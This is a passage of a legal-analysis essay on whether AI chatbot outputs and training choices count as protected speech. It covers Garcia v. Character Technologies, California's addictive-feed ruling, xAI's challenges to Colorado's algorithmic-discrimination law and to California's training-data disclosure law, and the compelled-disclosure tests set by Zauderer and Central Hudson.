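The defendants compared the chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Conway replied that they had to show how the app resembled such media, not just list them, and that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as WUFT (2025) reported. Courthouse News therefore overstated the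 ruling when it reported a finding that language models are not speech. A company with a better explanation, or more evidence about how its model works, could still persuade a judge that the output is speech.

Two other parts of the order are more useful to later courts. Conway allowed the developer to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, so a company may be able to raise that claim even if it is not a speaker itself. She also treated the app as a product, but only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. For instance, a missing age check might be a defect even if the First Amendment protected every word the chatbot produced.

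FIRE filed a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a tradition of protecting new media, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. The developer had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. The case later settled, according to Barthold, so it will produce no final judgment on whether the output was speech. Conway's order does not bind other courts.

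### California's "mirror" ruling

The second decision concerns social media, but its reasoning could reach chatbots. California's Senate Bill 976 bars platforms from sending minors "addictive feeds" without verifiable parental consent. The law uses that term for streams of posts that a platform personalises from a user's past behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the law also makes a feed without personalisation the default for minors and sets a default limit of one hour a day.

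NetChoice challenged the statute first. Judge Edward Davila blocked parts of it in December 2024, but not the feed rules. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him about those rules. TikTok, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, then asked him to stop California from enforcing the feed rules against them, arguing that the rules burdened their own speech and their users' rights. Davila refused on 5 August in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

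Davila accepted that a platform expresses a value judgment when it decides to bar content about self-harm, but he saw personalisation differently. A platform shows someone cat videos because its algorithm predicts that the person will watch them, whether or not anyone at the company thinks cats are good. In his view, such a feed is "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", so the companies had not shown that their personalised feeds conveyed a message or reflected human editorial judgment. Later in August, he also refused to block the rules during the companies' appeals because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

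Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, objects that the ruling harms minors as well as platforms, because it makes lawful content they enjoy harder to find. The ruling is also in some tension with *Moody*. According to the Supreme Court's summary of that decision, Facebook and YouTube rank posts mostly by users' interests and past activity, yet the majority still found expression in how the companies applied their standards to those feeds. Davila's approach requires a court to separate these two processes, even though they operate on the same feed.

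How a developer trains a language model affects whether its outputs are expressive, so a state can't show that they are no more expressive than a ranking of cat videos just by pointing out that both rely on prediction. A developer that rewards answers according to its own rubric is making the kind of value judgment that Davila thought expressive. If it merely rewards whatever keeps people chatting, the model is closer to what he described as a mirror. An order to stop training a companion chatbot for engagement would therefore raise a weaker speech objection than an order to change its answers about abortion. Even a chatbot trained for engagement differs from a feed, however, because it generates the words as well as choosing what to show.

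The ruling may also affect liability under Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what other people post. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reasons that a platform may lose this protection for content it adds itself, but should then be able to claim that content as its own expression. After Davila's order, courts may not accept that claim. A chatbot developer could then be denied Section 230 protection because the outputs are its own content, and also be denied First Amendment protection because they are not expressive enough.

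### What depends on the answer

If outputs are the developer's speech, a law that forbids particular answers is usually content-based and faces strict scrutiny. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, fears that courts would then strike down useful safety laws. Developers cannot control a model precisely, so a law meant to prevent instructions for the nerve agent VX might also have to penalise instructions for tear gas. A court could then find that the law restricts too much speech to be narrowly tailored. The same law would probably survive under the standard he proposes for listeners' rights.

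If outputs are not the developer's speech, the developer can no longer argue that a law requiring it to change an answer compels it to speak. Barthold warns that the government could then dictate what models must say. That would follow if the First Amendment did not apply at all, but few of the scholars discussed here go that far. Even Salib, who would protect listeners less than Barthold would, notes that courts have been unwilling to allow "narrowly partisan or political" limits on access to information. A law banning chatbots from criticising the governor should therefore fail under either scholar's view.

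Some speech objections would remain even if no output counted as anyone's speech. A statement that a state orders a company to publish about its model's risks is still the company's own speech, so xAI's objection to compelled disclosure would be unaffected. A developer could also argue that its written instructions to a model, or the ratings its staff give, are themselves expression. A law that punished people for publishing what a model had written for them would still regulate their speech.

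If model outputs and training choices were not protected speech, the vagueness claim would still be available but weaker, because the stricter test for laws that interfere with speech would not apply. xAI's equal-protection and Commerce Clause claims would not be affected, nor would an argument that federal law preempts a state's mandate.

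## When does a duty to change a model compel speech?

Even if the First Amendment protects training choices and outputs, a law that makes a developer change them may be valid. Governments often affect what businesses say when they regulate what businesses do. A law against racist hiring stops an employer from advertising for white applicants only, but that effect does not lead courts to treat the law as censorship. Developers and states dispute whether a mandate to change a model works like that hiring law or forces the developer to express the government's opinions.

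xAI argues in the first count of its complaint that Colorado's 2024 statute would force it to express the state's opinions. The company is alone in pressing this claim, since the Justice Department's complaint relies on equal protection, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains. The claim may now be moot, but a developer could make the same argument against a similar law in any other state.

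### xAI's argument

xAI starts from the claim that designing a model is an editorial activity, like designing a video game or programming a search engine. As evidence, it points out that rival models answer the same question differently. In one survey on gun control, most chatbots agreed that some countries had reduced their murder rates by banning guns or handguns completely. Grok and one other system disagreed. That difference could reflect what each developer decided about sources and candour.

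Another of xAI's examples is much weaker. A blogger told four chatbots that he needed petrol for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Only Grok answered "Drive", and xAI suggests that the others have "some form of eco-bias". More likely, they failed to account for the car having to be at the pump. A mistake like that doesn't express anyone's opinion, so two models can give different answers without either developer having made an editorial choice.

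xAI then argues that every way of complying would change Grok's design. It lists methods that researchers have proposed for reducing bias. A developer can add matching sentences to the training data, so that "he worked as an engineer" appears alongside "she worked as an engineer". It can reword the system prompt, suppress the parts of the network that contribute most to biased answers, or use reinforcement learning to discourage such answers. Because the statute required developers to document their mitigation measures, xAI infers that legislators expected changes of this kind.

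If a model's design is expression and a law requires changing it, the law compels speech. The Supreme Court's modern rule on compelled speech began with *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which held that public schools could not force pupils, in that case Jehovah's Witnesses, to salute the flag and recite the pledge. *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. The government wrote the message in both cases, whereas Colorado did not write anything for Grok to output. xAI can therefore draw a principle from these decisions, but they are not close precedents.

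*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) is closer, because it concerned editing. Florida required any newspaper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge. The paper could still publish whatever it liked, but the Court unanimously struck the law down because it took away the editors' control over what went into the paper. The Court also thought that editors might avoid controversy to keep from triggering the duty.

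In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an anti-discrimination law. The private organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade refused to let a gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish group march under its own banner, and the Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the parade was expression, even though the organisers had been lenient about who else could march, and that adding a contingent would change the parade's message. *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, relies on *Hurley* to argue that a developer can combine many voices in one model and still keep its speech rights. It equates training decisions with those of a newspaper's editorial board.

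The case most like xAI's is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which also involved a Colorado anti-discrimination law. Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the state could not force her to design them for those couples. Like xAI, she sued before the state had acted against her. The Congressional Research Service's *303 Creative v. Elenis* notes that she may not have received a real request for a same-sex wedding site. But Colorado agreed during the litigation that her websites would be expressive and would convey her own message, and it has made no similar concession about a hiring score produced by Grok.

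xAI adds that the law was content-based. The duty of care did not apply when a model answered questions about protein folding or wrote computer code, but it did apply when the same model generated material for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The attorney general would also have to examine what an output said to decide whether it broke the law. Finally, xAI argues that the exception for expanding an applicant pool to increase diversity made the law viewpoint-based, because Colorado was forbidding only the disparities it disliked. Any one of these arguments would normally lead to strict scrutiny, which xAI says the law could not survive.

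### Did xAI have to change Grok?

The claim that xAI could comply only by changing its model is doubtful. The duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, so xAI could have complied without changing Grok by copying the ban on high-stakes decisions from its consumer terms into its enterprise terms.

A developer that met the documentation duties could also have relied on the presumption of reasonable care, though probably not in every case. If the developer knew that its model marked women down and only recorded the fact, the attorney general would have had a good argument for rebutting the presumption.

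Having to give up a business to comply with a law is itself a burden. Florida's newspapers could have avoided printing replies by never attacking a candidate, and the Court in *Tornillo* counted that as part of the harm. If selling hiring scores is protected speech, Colorado can't defend its law by arguing that xAI was free to stop selling them. The option of avoiding the law by contract helps the state only if the law regulated something other than speech.

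### Laws aimed at conduct

Colorado has not yet filed a defence on the merits, so its arguments have to be inferred from the statute's text, the Supreme Court's cases on conduct and the work of scholars who doubt that AI outputs are speech.

The leading case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft and would have had the same interest if he had burned his in private. Under the Court's test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a law that burdens expression only incidentally is valid if it is within the government's power, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts expression no more than that interest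 requires.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) shows that a law regulating conduct can also require some speech. Many law schools refused to help military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by threatening to withhold federal money from universities that did not give the military the same access as other employers. The schools objected that they would have to send emails and post notices for recruiters. The Court held unanimously that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that an email giving the time and room of a recruiter's visit was incidental to that regulation. It added that Congress can ban racial discrimination in hiring even though an employer must then take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

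Midpage's digest of *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023) lists *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976) alongside *O'Brien* and *FAIR*. In *Runyon*, the Court allowed parents to send their children to private schools that taught segregation, but did not allow the schools to turn away Black children.

Unlike these schools and employers, developers only supply a tool that someone else uses to decide. The state's best answer is *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). The newspaper ran job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and a city commission ordered it to stop. The newspaper argued that the layout was an editorial judgment. The Court upheld the order by five votes to four, even though the newspaper was not the employer, because the columns helped employers discriminate illegally.

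A state could also compare such a law to product safety rules. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable under product liability law because the complaint was about the book's ideas. The court distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, since pilots use charts much as they use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to yield its intended result might also be a product. By that reasoning, a state could treat a faulty hiring score like a defective chart, but would have difficulty treating a chatbot's essay that way.

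The text of Colorado's statute fits this defence fairly well. SB 24-205, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination by the results of using a system. It did not require a model to say that diversity is good, and it limited the duty of care to systems involved in consequential decisions about people. Its exemption for obligations that would harm free-speech rights also helps the state, though courts don't always accept that such a clause cures a constitutional defect. Salib's argument that a model's outputs are not its developer's speech would help Colorado further, because the law would then not alter any message of xAI's.

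The state could also argue that an employment law is not content-based merely because it deals with employment. An investigator looking for discrimination would mostly compare how a system treated similar applicants, which is different from judging the merit of an opinion. *Hurley* is also less of an obstacle than it looks. The Court there accepted that anti-discrimination laws are generally constitutional. It objected because Massachusetts had applied one to the parade's message, when the organisers had not excluded gay people as such from marching.

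*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) limits how far the state can take this. Pharmacies sold records of which drugs individual doctors prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let others use them for purposes such as research. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three. It doubted that the data was a mere commodity, and said that creating and sharing information is speech. It also objected that Vermont had restricted the data because drug companies used it to persuade doctors.

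A state therefore can't avoid the First Amendment just by calling a model's output "data". But the *Sorrell* majority still accepted that a law directed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally, and it repeated the example of the "White Applicants Only" sign.

### What *Chiles* changed

Nine days before xAI sued, the US Supreme Court decided another Colorado case, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A 2019 statute banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, which it defined to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban as it applied to her. The lower courts thought the state was regulating professional conduct and needed only a rational basis. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law discriminated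 by viewpoint because it let a counsellor help a client to accept a gay identity but not to change it.

The Court sent the case back for stricter review, although SCOTUSblog reported a strong hint that the ban would fail. Inserra incorrectly describes the decision as a ruling that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to Chiles.

For AI laws, the most useful part of *Chiles* is its account of speech incidental to conduct. Gorsuch rejected the argument that a law escapes close review because it mostly regulates conduct, and asked instead whether it regulates speech in the particular case. If it does, the state can avoid strict scrutiny in two ways. It can show that it restricts the speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is. Or it can show that it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to content, as when a ban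 on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado could show neither. Its lawyers had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice, and clients were free to act on it.

xAI can use the first half of this reasoning. Most of what SB 24-205 regulated may have been business conduct, but xAI would still be entitled to strict scrutiny wherever the law reached only its speech. The second half favours the state. Clients can lawfully try to change their own behaviour, whereas an employer can't lawfully reject someone for being Black. If an output leads directly to an illegal rejection, the connection that was missing in *Chiles* is present.

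Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that the case would have been harder if the law had been based on content but not viewpoint. She noted that the Court has often applied a less demanding test when there is no realistic possibility that the government is trying to suppress ideas. Her remarks concerned health care and are not binding, but a state could argue that its rules for lending software pose no such risk either.

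Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that free-speech principles matter much less when a state restricts a professional's words incidentally, as part of regulating treatment. Colorado could make a similar argument about hiring and credit, which states have long regulated. But eight justices have rejected her approach, so a state defending a mandate will have to satisfy the majority's test.

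Colorado's AI statute, SB 24-205, had one weakness under that test. It borrowed the language of reasonable care from negligence law, but xAI points out that a developer could violate it even if no discrimination occurred. Gorsuch contrasted the therapy ban with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and he thought such requirements leave breathing room for speech. Colorado would answer that safety rules are meant to work before anyone gets hurt, just as car makers must fit working brakes before there is a crash. That is a good argument for regulating products, but it is weaker when the law regulates speech.

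### Three outputs from one model

Under *Chiles*, courts must look at what a law regulates in the particular case, so whether a duty to change a model compels speech may depend on which of the model's outputs is at issue. Suppose a Denver warehouse company licenses a general-purpose model and receives 300 applications for a supervisor's job.

If a company uses xAI's model to score job applicants out of 100, and its software automatically rejects anyone below 60, xAI could call one applicant's 54 an opinion about her suitability. *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999) gives that argument some support. The federal appeals court that covers Colorado held in that case that a rating agency's negative assessment of a school district's finances was protected opinion. But Moody's had published its view to investors generally, and a public body's finances are a public matter. In *Dun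 & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave less protection to a false credit report sent to five subscribers, partly because it concerned only private business. The applicant's score similarly goes to a single company and concerns only her.

An opinion can be part of an illegal act. A manager who tells an applicant that he won't hire her because women make poor supervisors is expressing an opinion, but a court can still punish the refusal to hire. In the warehouse example, the score itself produces the rejection, and no one reads it as an argument. If the model marked the applicant down because she is a woman, a law against that fits the exception in *Chiles* for speech integrally related to unlawful conduct. The connection is looser if a recruiter reads the score before deciding for herself, but *Pittsburgh Press* suggests that it may still be close enough.

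xAI's appeal to accuracy doesn't change this. It argues that users would lose "statistically accurate" explanations. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), however, an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, and the Supreme Court still held that the employer had discriminated illegally against individual women.

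The state's position is weaker if the model ignores sex but, for example, marks down anyone with a gap in employment, which affects more women than men. Whether the result is illegal depends on other discrimination laws. If none of them forbids it, the score is not part of any unlawful conduct.

A recruiter asks a model to summarize each applicant's CV in 150 words. Daniel and Danielle have identical experience, but the model writes that Daniel "led" a team and that Danielle "helped with" one. Unlike a score, the summary is prose that a person reads and thinks about. Even so, a rule requiring the model to describe identical records in the same way would not suppress any idea. It resembles a rule that bars an employment agency from writing worse references for women.

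Now suppose that Danielle has a two-year gap in her career, and a law requires summaries to omit such gaps because recruiters hold them against women. Employers may often lawfully consider a gap like this. The government would be hiding true information because it disliked how recruiters might use it, which is close to what Vermont did in *Sorrell*. A developer would have a strong case for heightened scrutiny. Colorado's statute did not expressly require any such omission, although a cautious developer might have made one to avoid a penalty.

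**An essay on affirmative action.** Suppose the recruiter asks the same model for an essay on whether universities should consider race in admissions. If the First Amendment protects the developer's choices about a model's answers at all, it protects them most strongly here. A law requiring the essay to present both sides would resemble the right of reply in *Tornillo*, and a law requiring it to favour affirmative action would be viewpoint-based. SB 24-205 imposed neither requirement, because the essay plays no part in a decision about anyone. The Court made a similar distinction in *Pittsburgh Press*, stressing that the newspaper remained free to criticise the city's ordinance and its enforcement.

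The same weights produce all three outputs, so if xAI retrained Grok to stop it from marking down women, the essay might change too. This is the most persuasive version of xAI's claim, but it depends on whether a developer can change the hiring tool alone. A developer might be able to do that by fine-tuning a separate version for the tool or changing only the tool's system prompt, and then the law would barely affect the essay. If the essay would change too, a court that saw the law as aimed at hiring decisions would probably treat that effect as an incidental burden and apply *O'Brien*. Neither side has yet presented evidence about how much changing a model's hiring decisions changes its other outputs.

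### Would the law survive strict scrutiny?

If a court agreed with xAI and applied strict scrutiny to the duty of care, it would probably find Colorado's interest compelling, since the Supreme Court has long accepted preventing discrimination as a compelling interest. Colorado would have a harder time proving how often AI systems discriminate. xAI points out that the legislature included no findings on this, so the state would have to supply the evidence in court.

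A law is overinclusive if it restricts speech that has little to do with its purpose. xAI objects that the statute covered unintended disparities as well as deliberate discrimination, although the word "unlawful" weakens that objection. It also says the law would apply when an employer used Grok to write interview questions or summarise writing samples, tasks that it says play "no direct role" in the final decision. Those are poor examples, because a model that suggested asking only women about childcare could easily affect who got the job. xAI's spreadsheet of clerkship applicants is a better example, if the statute did cover it.

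The duty of care applies only to systems used in consequential decisions. Inserra overlooks this limit when he says the law would create legal risks for Google's search summaries, Midjourney's images and the code that Claude writes. His prediction that developers would restrict lawful outputs to be safe is more convincing, because a company that can't predict every use of its system has a reason to be cautious everywhere.

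A law is underinclusive if it leaves out so much of the problem that the government's stated purpose becomes hard to believe. xAI says the diversity exception allowed the discrimination that Colorado claimed to oppose. But on its natural reading, the exception covered only expanding the pool of applicants, and Inserra leaves out the words about the applicant pool when he quotes it. The exception also depended on why someone used a system, not on what opinion the system expressed, so it was quite different from the rule in *Chiles*. Still, the state singled out one purpose for approval, and a judge might see that as favouring one side of a political argument.

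Even if xAI won on that point, it might gain little. xAI quotes *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) to show that Colorado's law was content-based. There, political consultants challenged a federal ban on robocalls to mobile phones because it had an exception for calls collecting government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exception was unconstitutional but struck down only the exception, so the consultants still could not make their calls. If a court treated SB 24-205 the same way, developers would still owe the duty of care and would lose the exception.

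xAI's argument about less restrictive alternatives is stronger. Federal and Colorado laws already prohibit intentional discrimination in employment, housing and credit, and both xAI and Inserra think the state should enforce those. The state could reply that laws about intent don't help when neither the developer nor the employer meant to discriminate. An employer often can't see why a model it has licensed ranks people as it does, while the developer can correct a fault once for every customer. But if "unlawful" meant that SB 24-205 covered only what other laws already prohibited, Colorado would need to explain why liability under those laws was not enough.

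The legislature's 2026 replacement law makes that harder to explain, because it drops the duty of care and relies instead on developers' liability under existing discrimination laws. xAI could cite it as a less restrictive alternative that Colorado itself chose. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove that the new law protects people less well than the old one. The milder law would count for much less under *O'Brien*, because the state would not have to show that it had picked the least restrictive option.

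## Can developers be made to disclose how models are trained and tested?

A legislature that doubts it can make developers change their models can instead make them publish information about those models. In 2026, Colorado dropped its duty of care but still required developers to inform deployers. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, observes that transparency rules are now central to AI regulation because the political will for anything else seems to be fading. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that supports such rules in court, calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation available. A disclosure rule leaves the model's weights, system prompt and filters unchanged, but it is still compelled speech because the company has to write and post a statement it would rather not make.

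Disclosure can also lead a developer to change its model. A company that must disclose training on private medical records may remove them to avoid complaints. In its challenge to a California disclosure law, xAI warns that developers may drop datasets they fear the state will consider biased (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The company calls the law an indirect attempt to influence what models say.

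Evidence from emissions reporting suggests that this kind of pressure can work. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, credited studies showing that mandatory reporting reduced companies' greenhouse gas emissions by about 7% to 8%. The court counted this in California's favour. But a state can regulate emissions directly, whereas the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with private speech to get a better balance of views. A state that defends a disclosure law as a way to correct chatbots' opinions therefore invites an objection it could avoid by defending the law as a way to help people choose between products.

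### How courts test a compelled disclosure

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review. A court can reach them by asking these questions in turn:

1. Is the required statement commercial speech? The core example is an advertisement, but many courts include facts about a product that help people decide whether to buy it. If the statement is not commercial, the court usually applies strict scrutiny.
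2. If it is commercial, is it "purely factual and uncontroversial"? If so, the state needs to show only that the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test, which comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).
3. If it is commercial but fails that description, does the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary? This is intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court set it out for commercial speech in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980).

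The facts of the two cases help explain why judges disagree about when to use each test. Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to add this. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned an electric utility from promoting electricity use, and the Court struck down the ban. Some judges therefore apply *Zauderer* to compelled commercial statements generally and *Central Hudson* to restrictions on commercial speech. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and a minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements.

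*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the use of the easier test. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Since then, companies have been able to argue that even a true statement fails the test if its subject is controversial.

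The Ninth Circuit at first read that limit narrowly. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), it upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, because the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. It later rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could make the same argument against a required warning about AI risk, on which experts disagree at least as much.

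### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their systems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the law's list of twelve topics. Most require simple facts, such as the datasets' sources or owners, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Two require the developer to give reasons, by describing how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and what it meant to achieve by any cleaning or modification.

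California's training-data disclosure requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It applies to companies of any size but exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

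xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. It argued that the law was content-based because it dictated what xAI must say about its models, and viewpoint-based because it exempted systems built for favoured purposes. The second argument is weak. An exemption for aircraft software depends on what the software does and has no obvious connection with anyone's opinions. xAI had better material in a state senate analysis of the bill, which mentioned identifying and mitigating biases.

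The company also argued that the law would not help consumers. It said that most people judge a chatbot by its answers and that only rivals have the expertise to exploit a list of datasets. It suggested that test results would be more useful and pointed to the "model cards" it already publishes about how its models perform.

Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused the injunction on 4 March. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare the models on the market. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might check whether a model was trained on medical data. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they suspected of political bias, but Bernal considered that a legitimate reason for choosing a product. The strongest language about bias had come from a labour federation that supported the bill, and he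 found nothing in the statute's text to suggest that California was trying to influence outputs.

Bernal was inclined to regard the required information as factual and uncontroversial, which would have meant applying *Zauderer*. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test, he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, since evidence might show that broad summaries do little for consumers or that California demanded more than it needed. But an injunction requires a likelihood of success, and he lacked the information to find one. He also thought, at this stage, that the vagueness claim was unlikely to succeed, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

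### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The company says that commercial speech covers only proposals to buy or sell, and that it has no economic motive to publish its data sources. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that a cigarette maker has no motive to print health warnings either. The group compares the summaries to the list of ingredients on a food packet and notes that xAI's own lawyer used that comparison in arguing that its data was secret. It also contends that Bernal should have applied *Zauderer*, since *CTIA* had already extended that test beyond deceptive advertising. As a reading of Ninth Circuit precedent, that seems right. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which this free-speech organisation also supports relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate product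 information.

xAI also argues that requiring it to publish its data sources would destroy valuable trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. California replies that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. The summaries that companies have posted so far are very general. OpenAI's, for example, divides its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If summaries this general are enough to comply, the requirement places little burden on xAI but also does little to help consumers compare chatbots.

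The judges heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the duty to publish was still in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, not whether the law is valid.

California's lawyers rely on reasoning that the Supreme Court may review. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel held that Oregon could treat drug companies' reports of economic information about particular medicines as commercial speech. The panel left open whether *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* applied. The companies have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), they ask whether correcting product-specific "information asymmetries"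 is enough for a reporting rule to receive and survive intermediate scrutiny.

The Court asked for the federal government's views on 22 June. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, notes that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions a term, which suggests that the justices are seriously considering the case. xAI (2026) also filed a brief with the Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. A win for the drug companies could remove much of the support for Bernal's ruling.

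### Facts about a product and opinions about a problem

California has lost in court when it has required companies to describe social problems as well as their own products. A 2022 statute required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But it applied strict scrutiny because a company reporting whether and how it dealt with "misinformation" would reveal its opinion about what counts as misinformation, in terms set by the state.

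X also sued over New York's similar law, and that suit was dismissed in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites the Second Circuit's decision in *Volokh v. James* (2025) for the view that a company may have to state factual, uncontroversial terms on which it provides its service. A national platform may therefore have to explain its approach to hate speech to one state's officials but not to another's.

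*Sanchez* gives the clearest account yet of where the Ninth Circuit would draw the line on compelled disclosure. The case concerned two California climate laws. One requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report emissions from their own operations, from the energy they buy, and from suppliers, customers and the rest of their value chain. The other requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change.

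A divided panel allowed the first two kinds of emissions report because they gave investors useful facts about a company's own operations and did not require the company to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. The panel found the other requirements probably unconstitutional. Value-chain emissions depended on other businesses' conduct and had too little connection with the reporting company's own transactions. The risk reports required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to judge how a business should respond. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the majority saw these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject.

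*Sanchez* is also a preliminary ruling, and the losing side may seek further review. But unless a larger panel rehears it, the judges in xAI's appeal will have to follow its legal reasoning, which helps California. The size of a dataset and the date of its collection are facts about the developer's own operations, but the explanation of why a developer cleaned its data is more open to challenge. If xAI removed extremist forums from its training data, its reason might reveal what it considers extremist. Still, unlike the social media law, AB 2013 does not list disfavoured topics, and many developers could probably comply by saying they removed duplicates and spam.

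### Safety reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced systems, to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. These laws are harder to defend than AB 2013 because they require developers to disclose judgments as well as facts.

Suppose a developer asks its model 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens and the model refuses 190 of them. A duty to publish that result would resemble the emissions reporting requirement that survived in *Sanchez*. It would also be awkward for xAI to object, because it told Bernal that reports of testing are far more useful to consumers than lists of data. A duty to describe the safety policy that a company already follows should be fairly safe too, by analogy with the terms of service in *X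 Corp*.

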